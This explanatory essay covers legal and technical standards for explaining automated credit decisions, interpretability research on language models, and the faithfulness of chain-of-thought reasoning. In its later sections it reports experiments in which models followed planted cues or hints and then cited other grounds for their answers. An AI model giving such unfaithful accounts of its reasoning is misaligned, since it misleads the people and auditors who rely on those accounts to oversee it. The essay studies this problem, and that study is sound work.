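A woman called CK in the judgment wanted a mobile phone contract at €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In October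 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

That judgment was final, but CK received nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already met its obligation, even though the agency had told her nothing new since the judgment. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court then appointed an expert to work out exactly what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed:

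- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to produce a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check these disclosures. A court order would then have given her data that a group of applicants has to collect from volunteers.

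The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information CK received, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment the phone company received treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The two could hardly describe the same calculation. CK may have been in much the same position as the invented applicant who received the false letter about two years at one address.

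### What the Court required

When the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" meant, the judges started by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words stress importance. The English and German words can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The judges treated all these meanings as complementary, so an explanation would have to be both useful and understandable to its reader.

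The judges then ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. It must let the person understand which of their data the system used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the system used them. A complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges derived these requirements mainly from the explanation's purpose, which is to help people use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision. Nobody can do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

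Disclosing a complex formula does not meet the requirement, and neither does describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The formula fails because most people refused a phone contract could not use it to argue with the company, not because the Court found it inaccurate or irrelevant. The judgment refers to a "complex" formula, so the lender's sum of three terms might be acceptable if the letter also gave the pass mark, but the millions of values in a neural network would not be.

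The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find a simpler explanation sufficient, in which the agency tells CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues recommend this kind of counterfactual explanation. For the refused loan applicant, it would be a letter with the three counterfactuals about missed payments, income and address. But the Court left the national judge to decide whether such an explanation is sufficient.

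No one asked a sample of phone customers what they found intelligible. This omission hardly matters for algorithms, which few customers can read, but it matters more for counterfactual explanations, which people can find easy to read and still misinterpret.

### Who checks whether it is true

The Vienna court had also asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can determine whether it is accurate. It pointed out that a company could otherwise provide false information. The Court of Justice answered only part of this question. An explanation must describe what the company actually did, so a false one is unlawful. If the agency's real profile of CK differed from the one it had shown her, it had to explain how it arrived at the real one. People can also obtain the personal data that went into a decision and look for errors. But the Court did not require companies to give people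 enough information to verify the explanation itself.

Verification would often involve other people's data or a company's secrets, as the expert's list of scores did. The Court ruled that a company that wants to withhold information on these grounds must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that this law was incompatible with the GDPR because a country cannot decide in advance how those interests will be balanced.

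This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company. The body that decides can also examine the evidence, since the GDPR allows data protection authorities to demand any information they need and binds their staff to secrecy. Such an authority can in effect act as an auditor, and providers then have a much weaker case for refusing an audit because they fear leaks. The authority still needs people who know how to test a model.

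CK herself may receive only a clear letter and an assurance that someone else has checked it. That is better than the letter alone, and it is probably the most an individual can expect when the evidence concerns thousands of other people.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have long had a narrower duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

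The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose which reasons to give. One is to identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. This is essentially the calculation behind the loan attributions, so the lender would list missed payments first and length of residence second. The commentary does not require the lender to describe how or why either factor counted against her, so the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

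Like the attributions, this notice shows an applicant which records to check for errors, but not which change would be enough to change the decision. To learn that, she would need the counterfactual letter that the Court of Justice suggested. The American standard of "specific reasons" is easier to enforce than "meaningful information" because it requires less. An inspector with the lender's formula and records can recalculate the reasons and compare them with the notice.

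### Criteria for people who inspect systems

Auditors have to find more specific criteria than the laws provide. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, gives a detailed list. It first appeared in German in 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft.

Under the catalogue, a system's operator first rates the harm that could result from a lack of transparency as low, medium or high. Customers' queries about credit are an example of medium harm. But the rating is high whenever a lack of transparency would break the law, so a European lender that makes decisions automatically should now choose "high". The operator then sets and justifies criteria for its explanations, and documents the measures and tests that show whether it has met them. An assessor examines all this.

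The catalogue offers the operator several criteria for explanations to users and affected persons. The closest to a collective verdict is that "a significant proportion" of the test persons consulted confirmed that the explanations were clear and comprehensible. These test persons should be about as qualified as the people who will receive the explanations, so a lender couldn't, for example, rely on its own data scientists.

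The catalogue does not specify how large a significant proportion is. Suppose a lender consults 20 people and 14 of them find its letters clear. With a sample this small, the share of all applicants who would find them clear could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Under the criterion as written, the lender could report the 70% as a success, while an assessor could object that half of all applicants might be confused.

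Test persons judge only clarity. The catalogue lists accuracy separately, as the requirement that an explanation correctly reflect the system, including its errors. It also suggests that an explanation should hold for many similar cases. For explanations aimed at experts, Poretschkin and colleagues describe a sanity check that requires access to the system. The developer retrains the model on data with randomly shuffled labels and produces the explanations again. If an image classifier's heat maps barely change, they were probably just tracing the edges of objects and had little to do with how the model classified the image.

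This division of labour is sensible, but the operator chooses its own criteria. Although the catalogue offers accuracy as one possible basis for evaluating explanations and says that tests should take fidelity into account, an operator still has some room to emphasise the criteria its letters already meet.

### A scorecard for medical devices

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a more uniform report for medical devices. All four work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices, but the paper is a research proposal and not a rule. Its scorecard describes an explanation method, its intended users and its known limitations, and then rates it on four criteria:

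| Criterion | What it measures | Who or what supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Computed comparison |
| Plausibility | Whether the explanation matches what experts consider relevant | Experts' annotations or a known correct answer |
| Fidelity | Whether the explanation reflects how the model works | Tests on the model |
| Usefulness | Whether the explanation improves or speeds up the user's work | Studies with medical professionals |

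Lago and colleagues tried the first three on a model that finds breast lesions. They used 150 artificial mammograms, half with a lesion, so they knew where every lesion was. Two methods produced heat maps of the regions behind the model's output. Ablation CAM removes parts of the model to see how much each contributes, and Eigen CAM summarises the main patterns in the model's internal values.

The heat maps changed noticeably when the researchers lowered the simulated radiation dose or rotated the image, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM's heat maps matched the lesions better than Eigen CAM's and scored higher on fidelity. No doctors took part, so the study does not show whether either kind of heat map would help anyone find a lesion.

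Lago and colleagues recommend checking consistency, plausibility and fidelity first, and not showing clinicians any method that does badly. This order saves money, but a developer who used plausibility as a filter might discard a heat map like the one that highlighted the hospital's name, and keep the faulty model it exposed. Lago and colleagues also conclude that plausibility and fidelity need separate evaluation.

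The scorecard has no pass mark. Thresholds have to be set and justified for each application, so two manufacturers could report identical scores and reach opposite verdicts. Omitting a pass mark is defensible for a report whose readers have different needs, but it leaves open whether an explanation is sufficient.

Researchers wrote both documents. Ten researchers at the Fraunhofer institute and the University of Bonn produced the catalogue, while Lago and colleagues built on earlier research. Users are involved only afterwards, as test subjects. They can report that an explanation is unclear or unhelpful, but they have no say in whether clarity or speed is the right thing to measure. The catalogue requires domain knowledge in choosing the criteria for explanations meant for experts, and gives the example of doctors advising on a system that analyses blood counts. It has no such requirement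 for affected persons, even though a refused applicant might well consider "tells me what to do next" the most important criterion.

### One refusal, two criteria

Criteria that all look reasonable can lead to different judgments of the same letter. The lender's formula is a weighted sum, and for such models the catalogue requires the operator to name the inputs with the largest coefficients after normalising, which means putting all inputs on a comparable scale. A common method is to multiply each weight by the input's standard deviation, a measure of how much the input typically varies between applicants. Suppose the standard deviations are €20,000 for income, one for missed payments, and five years for time at an address.

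| Input | Weight | Standard deviation | Normalised coefficient | Her attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −3 | 1 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | 5 | −2 |

A letter that follows the rule would tell the applicant that years at her address matter most and income comes second. This describes the formula accurately and would be the same for every applicant, but it misleads her about why she was refused, because her income was exactly average and her missed payments counted most against her.

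The Court of Justice requires an explanation that lets her understand and contest the decision. A national judge might well reject the letter about coefficients, since the Austrian court found "equal weighting" inadequate, and that was also a statement about weights. The judge would probably accept the letter with the three counterfactuals.

But the counterfactual letter does not meet the catalogue's rule, because it doesn't identify the most important inputs. The catalogue allows counterfactuals for models that are too complex to interpret directly, so the same letter could become acceptable if the lender replaced its formula with a neural network.

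| Letter | Names the inputs with the largest coefficients | Test readers find it clear | Shows what the lender actually did, so that she can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Years at your address count most, then income" | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Three true counterfactuals | No | Probably | Yes |
| False letter about two years at one address | Yes, the largest | Probably | No |

The first two columns come from the catalogue and the third from the Court. The lender could satisfy all three by sending the first two letters together, though the applicant would then have to work out why income "counts" when hers made no difference.

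The false letter does alarmingly well, since it mentions the input with the largest coefficient and most readers would find it clear. The catalogue's accuracy criterion would exclude it if the lender had adopted that criterion and tested the letter against the formula. The Court's criterion also excludes it, but only after an authority or a judge finds that it is false.

### Met on paper

One objection is that a company can meet a list of requirements without anyone understanding anything. A provider could write complete and correct instructions that no loan officer opens. Many of the catalogue's requirements are for documentation, and an operator that misses one of its own criteria has to document that too. Where the catalogue does involve people, the criterion is whether they find an explanation clear, but participants in the experiment with 16 loan applications overrated their own understanding.

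The Omnibus has weakened the AI Act's literacy requirement. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they now only have to support its development, and under the amended article they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A lender can comply by offering its loan officers a course, even if they don't learn to interpret a score.

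Officials can also accept an empty explanation. A court found that the credit agency had not done enough, but the City of Vienna later decided that it had, even though the agency had disclosed nothing more.

Changing what the lists contain could correct part of the fault. The catalogue lets operators set their own quantitative criteria. A lender could require that at least eight in ten test readers pick, from several options, a change that would get the applicant her loan. Nobody could meet this criterion with documents alone, and the false letter would fail it because the change it recommends would not get her the loan.

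The other reply is that a fixed criterion, even a poor one, gives people something to hold a company to. CK could quote the words "meaningful information" to an authority and to several courts, and point out that what the agency had told her contradicted what it had told the phone company. If a panel of customers had approved the agency's explanations by majority vote, she would have had no obvious ground of appeal, only her disagreement with the majority. Her case also helps people who never went to court, because the Court's interpretation binds the courts of every EU country.

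However, more than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in her favour and the ruling in Luxembourg, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would persist for so long over a contract worth €10 a month. CK was also unusually lucky, since the agency's own information contradicted its assessment. An applicant whose letter gives a plausible but false explanation has no such clue and would have no reason to complain.

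The reply therefore holds only if the criterion is public, the company cannot choose a more convenient one, and someone with access to the system also tests explanations that nobody has complained about. "A significant proportion" meets none of these conditions when the lender picks the criterion, the number and the test participants, and keeps the results in its own files.

Users' judgements could still serve as evidence in a dispute if an authority collected them. Judges have so far relied on their own sense of what an ordinary customer can follow. If an authority gave a lender's letters to a few hundred applicants and most of them drew the wrong conclusion about what to change, that would be better evidence than a judge's own sense that the letters were not intelligible.

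## Do specialists agree on when a language model has been explained?

An authority that can demand a lender's model still has to decide what counts as a correct explanation of it. This is easy for the loan formula, because anyone can compare an explanation with its three weights. If a language model made the decisions, the authority would have to ask specialists. It could not rely much on their answer if other specialists with the same access would have given a different one.

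Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains neural networks by what their internal parts do. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. By this definition, two specialists with different goals could study the same network and only one might understand it. The review combines the views of more than 25 researchers, who state that it does not necessarily reflect the view of any one of them.

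They divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Even the first step is difficult, because the boundaries between parts are harder to see than in an engine. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and some of what a language model represents may be spread over several layers.

### Mary and John

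GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in the form of a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that is responsible for a particular behaviour. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

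They worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence, replaced what one head passed on with what it had produced for a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and recorded how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. A large fall meant that the head mattered. They then looked for the heads that influenced that one. The most important heads do three jobs:

- Duplicate token heads register that "John" has already occurred, and where.
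- S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the next group away from "John".
- Name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The network is more complicated than this list suggests. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name mover heads, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Two heads consistently made the right name less likely.

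If the explanation is right and the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating Mary's name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the duplicate token heads' role, although they admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

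### Three tests for a circuit

A language model gives every possible next word a score. In these sentences, the right name scored 3.56 points higher than the wrong one on average, and Wang and colleagues used this difference to test their circuit against three criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone does the task about as well as the whole model | It kept 87% of the lead |
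| Completeness | The circuit and the model still perform alike after the same parts are removed from both | Usually met, but with gaps of up to 3.09 points |
| Minimality | Every part makes a difference, at least when certain others are missing | Every head changed the lead by at least 1% |

"Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the debate about explanations. It measures how well the circuit performs when the researchers replace everything outside it with average values. A circuit can perform well on this test without including everything the model uses. Suppose a lender's software contains two identical checks for missed payments, and either is enough for a refusal. An explanation that mentions only one check predicts every decision, but if a programmer relied on it and deleted that check, the software would still refuse the same people.

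The completeness test checks for this kind of omission. Since 26 heads can be combined in about 67 million ways, Wang and colleagues could try only some of the removals. The gaps were small when they removed heads at random or one whole group at a time. But a program that searched for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap almost as large as the model's entire lead. They therefore say their circuit fails the hardest test.

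A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the two contrary heads, came even closer to the full model's performance, with a gap of 0.1 points instead of 0.46. Anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred it, but removing parts at random easily showed that it was incomplete.

The criteria have no set passing threshold, and they can conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *Evaluating Explanations* that a circuit cannot always meet all three. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), which includes this circuit among its case studies, reports that small and apparently reasonable changes in how researchers switch off the rest of the model often change the faithfulness score significantly.

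### Eighty-five perfect circuits

Even a perfect score would not establish that a model has been explained if several explanations could achieve it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable.

They trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks so that they could list all or nearly all of the possible explanations. One task was XOR, which gives the answer 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so a network that uses one is not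 using the other.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the field's usual strategies on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first searched for circuits that could do the task alone, and found 85 that never made a mistake. They then looked for the logical step each neuron in a circuit could be performing, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

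The other strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. This is a demanding causal test because the neurons must still match the algorithm when the experimenter changes their values. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Most of the explanations from the two strategies were incompatible because they described different steps or put the same steps in different places.

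Feature attribution methods contradict each other too, but those methods measure different things. Here, rival explanations passed the same test with full marks.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow these to one interpretation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different interpretation.

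These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models might behave differently. But they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

### What two analysts would file

Two 2026 studies of language models reach different conclusions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but each kind also worked on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared connections achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

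Makou and colleagues conclude that the search program picks one of many equivalent circuits, more or less by accident. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two. If their conclusion holds generally, specialists could disagree about a model's circuits while agreeing about what it computes.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method of analysis and got a less reassuring result. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation on the system's general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who studied the same model with the same software would file the same statement. The study used GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task.

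An analyst has to make seven choices, including how to switch off parts of the model and how to score the result. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of options from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a standard statement. Two statements chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) to a few components, mainly in the late layers.

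Part of this disagreement comes from poor circuits. A third of the pool had only ten connections, and accuracy rose with circuit size from about 51%, barely better than guessing between the two names, to 95%. A minimum faithfulness score would have excluded the worst circuits. Analysts with large circuits would have agreed, but on a statement that didn't explain how the model did the task. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same statement, and so did random selections of that many connections, because a selection that large touches every component.

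When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, disagreement fell to 27.1%. At equal sizes, the statements were also more stable than those from random circuits, so the method does better than chance. This single-author study covered one small model and one task, so it cannot show how often analysts would disagree about a modern system.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Makou and colleagues used one search method throughout, and their circuits were interchangeable. Mahale's circuits came from many methods, and their agreement on which sentences they got right was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015). Analysts may therefore find equivalent circuits when they share a method, but describe different things when they don't.

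*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. If the same is true of a model that judges loans, the least settled explanations would be those for borderline applicants, who have the most reason to ask for one.

### Ranking explanations by their virtues

Specialists have published conflicting explanations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained how small networks learn to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as two ways of reordering a set of objects, and offered four lines of evidence. Other researchers then proposed a different mechanism for the same task. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), both papers had passed peer review and looked credible. A third paper later found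 that each explanation was partly right.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this dispute to argue that the field needs reasons for preferring one explanation to another. They take them from four schools in the philosophy of science. An explanation has to be causal and testable to qualify at all. Among those that qualify, they give most importance to simplicity, to success in predicting new data, and to being "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They measure the last by the expression

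log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this value.

This helps the auditor whose file of past decisions fitted both the old loan formula and its rival with the 30-year exception. The exception makes the formula more complex without making it more accurate, so deleting it raises the value, and the auditor chooses the plain formula. However, the network might really contain the exception, in which case the auditor has chosen the wrong explanation because it looked better.

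Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider these virtues reliable signs of truth, not proof. They acknowledge that the virtues can conflict and that the field has no settled measure of simplicity. If one specialist counts the parts that an explanation mentions and another measures the length of its description, they could rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The framework makes such a disagreement explicit, but the specialists would still have to settle it by judgement.

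### Guarantees and their price

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) replace some of that judgement with a calculation. They trained 151 small models to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then examined the models' internal values and worked out that each model gives larger numbers more weight (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one) and copies the number with the most weight to the output.

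They then used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the models. Wherever the explanation left something out, they had to assume that the unexplained part lowered accuracy as much as possible. A vague or false explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but not make it false.

| Proof | Calculations needed, roughly | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every possible input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
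| Use the model's division into three components | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how the components work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The last proof needs the most understanding and the least calculation, but it guarantees much less than the models achieve. This is because the explanation is only approximately true, and small errors add up when one assumes the worst about each. Among proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. Specialists can therefore compare two explanations by these guarantees, without asking which seems more convincing.

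The same method helped resolve the dispute about groups. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) combined the two earlier explanations and used the result to prove guarantees for many of the models it examined. When the proofs failed, the model often did not fit the explanation.

These models have a single layer or do little more than arithmetic. Gross and colleagues expect accumulating errors to be a serious obstacle in larger networks, which have many more of them. A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for "the largest number" but not for "creditworthy". A lender could ask instead for a proof that its network agrees with the old formula for at least 95% of applicants, although nobody yet knows how to produce one for a large language model. The strongest guarantee in the table comes from trying every input, which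 requires no understanding of the model. Someone who only wants assurance might prefer that guarantee to any explanation.

### Calls for common standards

Reviews from 2026 suggest that specialists agree on the problem but not yet on a solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that different methods use incompatible measures and that researchers often report hand-picked examples, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. It proposes judging every method on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and how well people can interpret the result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) instead judges findings by whether others can refute them, reproduce them and use them to predict behaviour. None of the four families of methods it considers clearly meets all three criteria.

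Lan and colleagues doubt that anyone can write good standards yet. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failures and criticisms, and where guidelines would develop from what worked. They want the guidelines to set minimum requirements, not to serve as a checklist for certifying studies. This approach is sensible for a young field, but an authority handling a complaint can't wait for the guidelines to mature.

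Mahale's proposal would be easier to adopt soon. Analysts would list every setting that a competent colleague could defend, run them all, and report how often the results support the statement they want to file. At the loosest tolerance Mahale considered, the most common statement would need support from 80% of the results. The authority would not have to decide which setting was correct, but it would have to trust the analysts' list, since a lender could leave out settings that gave unwelcome results.

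### Reasons in the model's own words

Most people who use a language model see the reasons it writes, not its circuits. Many current models also produce a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps before the answer. Specialists cannot compare this text directly with the model's internal process, so they look for signs that the text does not match it.

| Test | What the researchers do | Sign of unfaithfulness |
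|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Add a cue that favours one answer | The answer follows the cue, but the reasons don't mention it |
| Damaged reasoning | Cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake | The answer stays the same |
| Contradictory questions | Ask two questions that can't have the same answer | The model gives the same answer twice and supports it with different reasons |

A researcher might add a note to a loan application saying that a senior colleague favours refusal. If the model then refuses an applicant it had accepted, and cites only her missed payments, its explanation has left out the note that changed the decision.

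Experiments have found such omissions. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes early experiments in which models followed superficial cues and then justified their answers on other grounds, or reached the right answer despite errors inserted in their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions that contained no planted hints. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

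No single rate describes how faithful these explanations are. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of models with public weights, summarises earlier evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also notes that a comparison that favoured reasoning models used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

Specialists also disagree about what the tests measure. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports the objection that they check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. The test with damaged reasoning illustrates the problem. A woman who has done a sum in her head will ignore a mistake that someone inserts in her notes, even if her original notes described her method correctly. Her ignoring it shows that she no longer needed the notes, but not whether they were accurate.

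The titles of two 2025 works, both cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), summarise the main positions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called its paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. METR, which evaluates AI models, replied in a post that a chain of thought "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'". Both can be right, because an incomplete account can be very useful to one reader and nearly worthless to another.

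Suppose a model refuses 1,000 applicants, and nationality influenced 100 of the refusals. The model's explanations mention nationality in 30 of those 100 cases and in none of the other 970 refusals. An auditor who reads all the explanations finds the 30 cases, which are more than enough to start an investigation. An applicant whose explanation doesn't mention nationality learns very little, because her chance of being among the 100 falls only from 10% to about 7% (70 in 970).

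*Lie to Me* draws on research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how easily a reader can tell from the text what influenced the answer. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. The auditor may only need the explanations to reveal a fault somewhere, but the applicant needs hers to include the factor that decided her case.

### Deferring to the specialists

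People routinely rely on experts whose work they can't check, such as doctors and structural engineers. A loan applicant could rely on specialists' explanations of AI systems in the same way, and for some questions the specialists' disputes wouldn't affect her. She doesn't care whether a model compares names in its early or late layers. If two competing circuits both imply that an income of €55,000 would get her the loan, she can use that answer without choosing between them, and an auditor can confirm it by running the model.

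The disputes do affect her when she asks why the model refused her, or how it would treat someone unlike any past applicant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can differ without limit on new data. It also describes a mistake that matters when checking for discrimination. A researcher may find that a network's internal values reveal some fact and conclude that the network uses that fact, when it might not. One specialist could therefore report that the lender's model relies on nationality, while another finds a circuit in it that does the task perfectly without nationality.

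An applicant who wanted to defer to a specialist would have to choose one, knowing little except their reputations and how convincing each of them sounded. The lender would have an advantage, because it could try several defensible methods and hire the analyst whose method produced the most convenient statement, without anyone lying. A panel of specialists would help only if they worked separately and used different methods, since analysts who share a method may also share its errors.

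Deferring to specialists therefore doesn't settle whether an explanation is sufficient, but specialists can run tests that applicants can't. Outsiders can still hold them to some conditions without understanding circuits. An authority could require specialists to choose their methods before seeing the results and to predict the model's decisions on 100 new applications. Anyone could see that a specialist who predicted 95 correctly did better than one who predicted 70. But accurate predictions would not reveal whether the model used nationality or a proxy such as time at an address. To find out, the specialists would have to change one while holding the other constant, and the authority would have to know enough to request that test.
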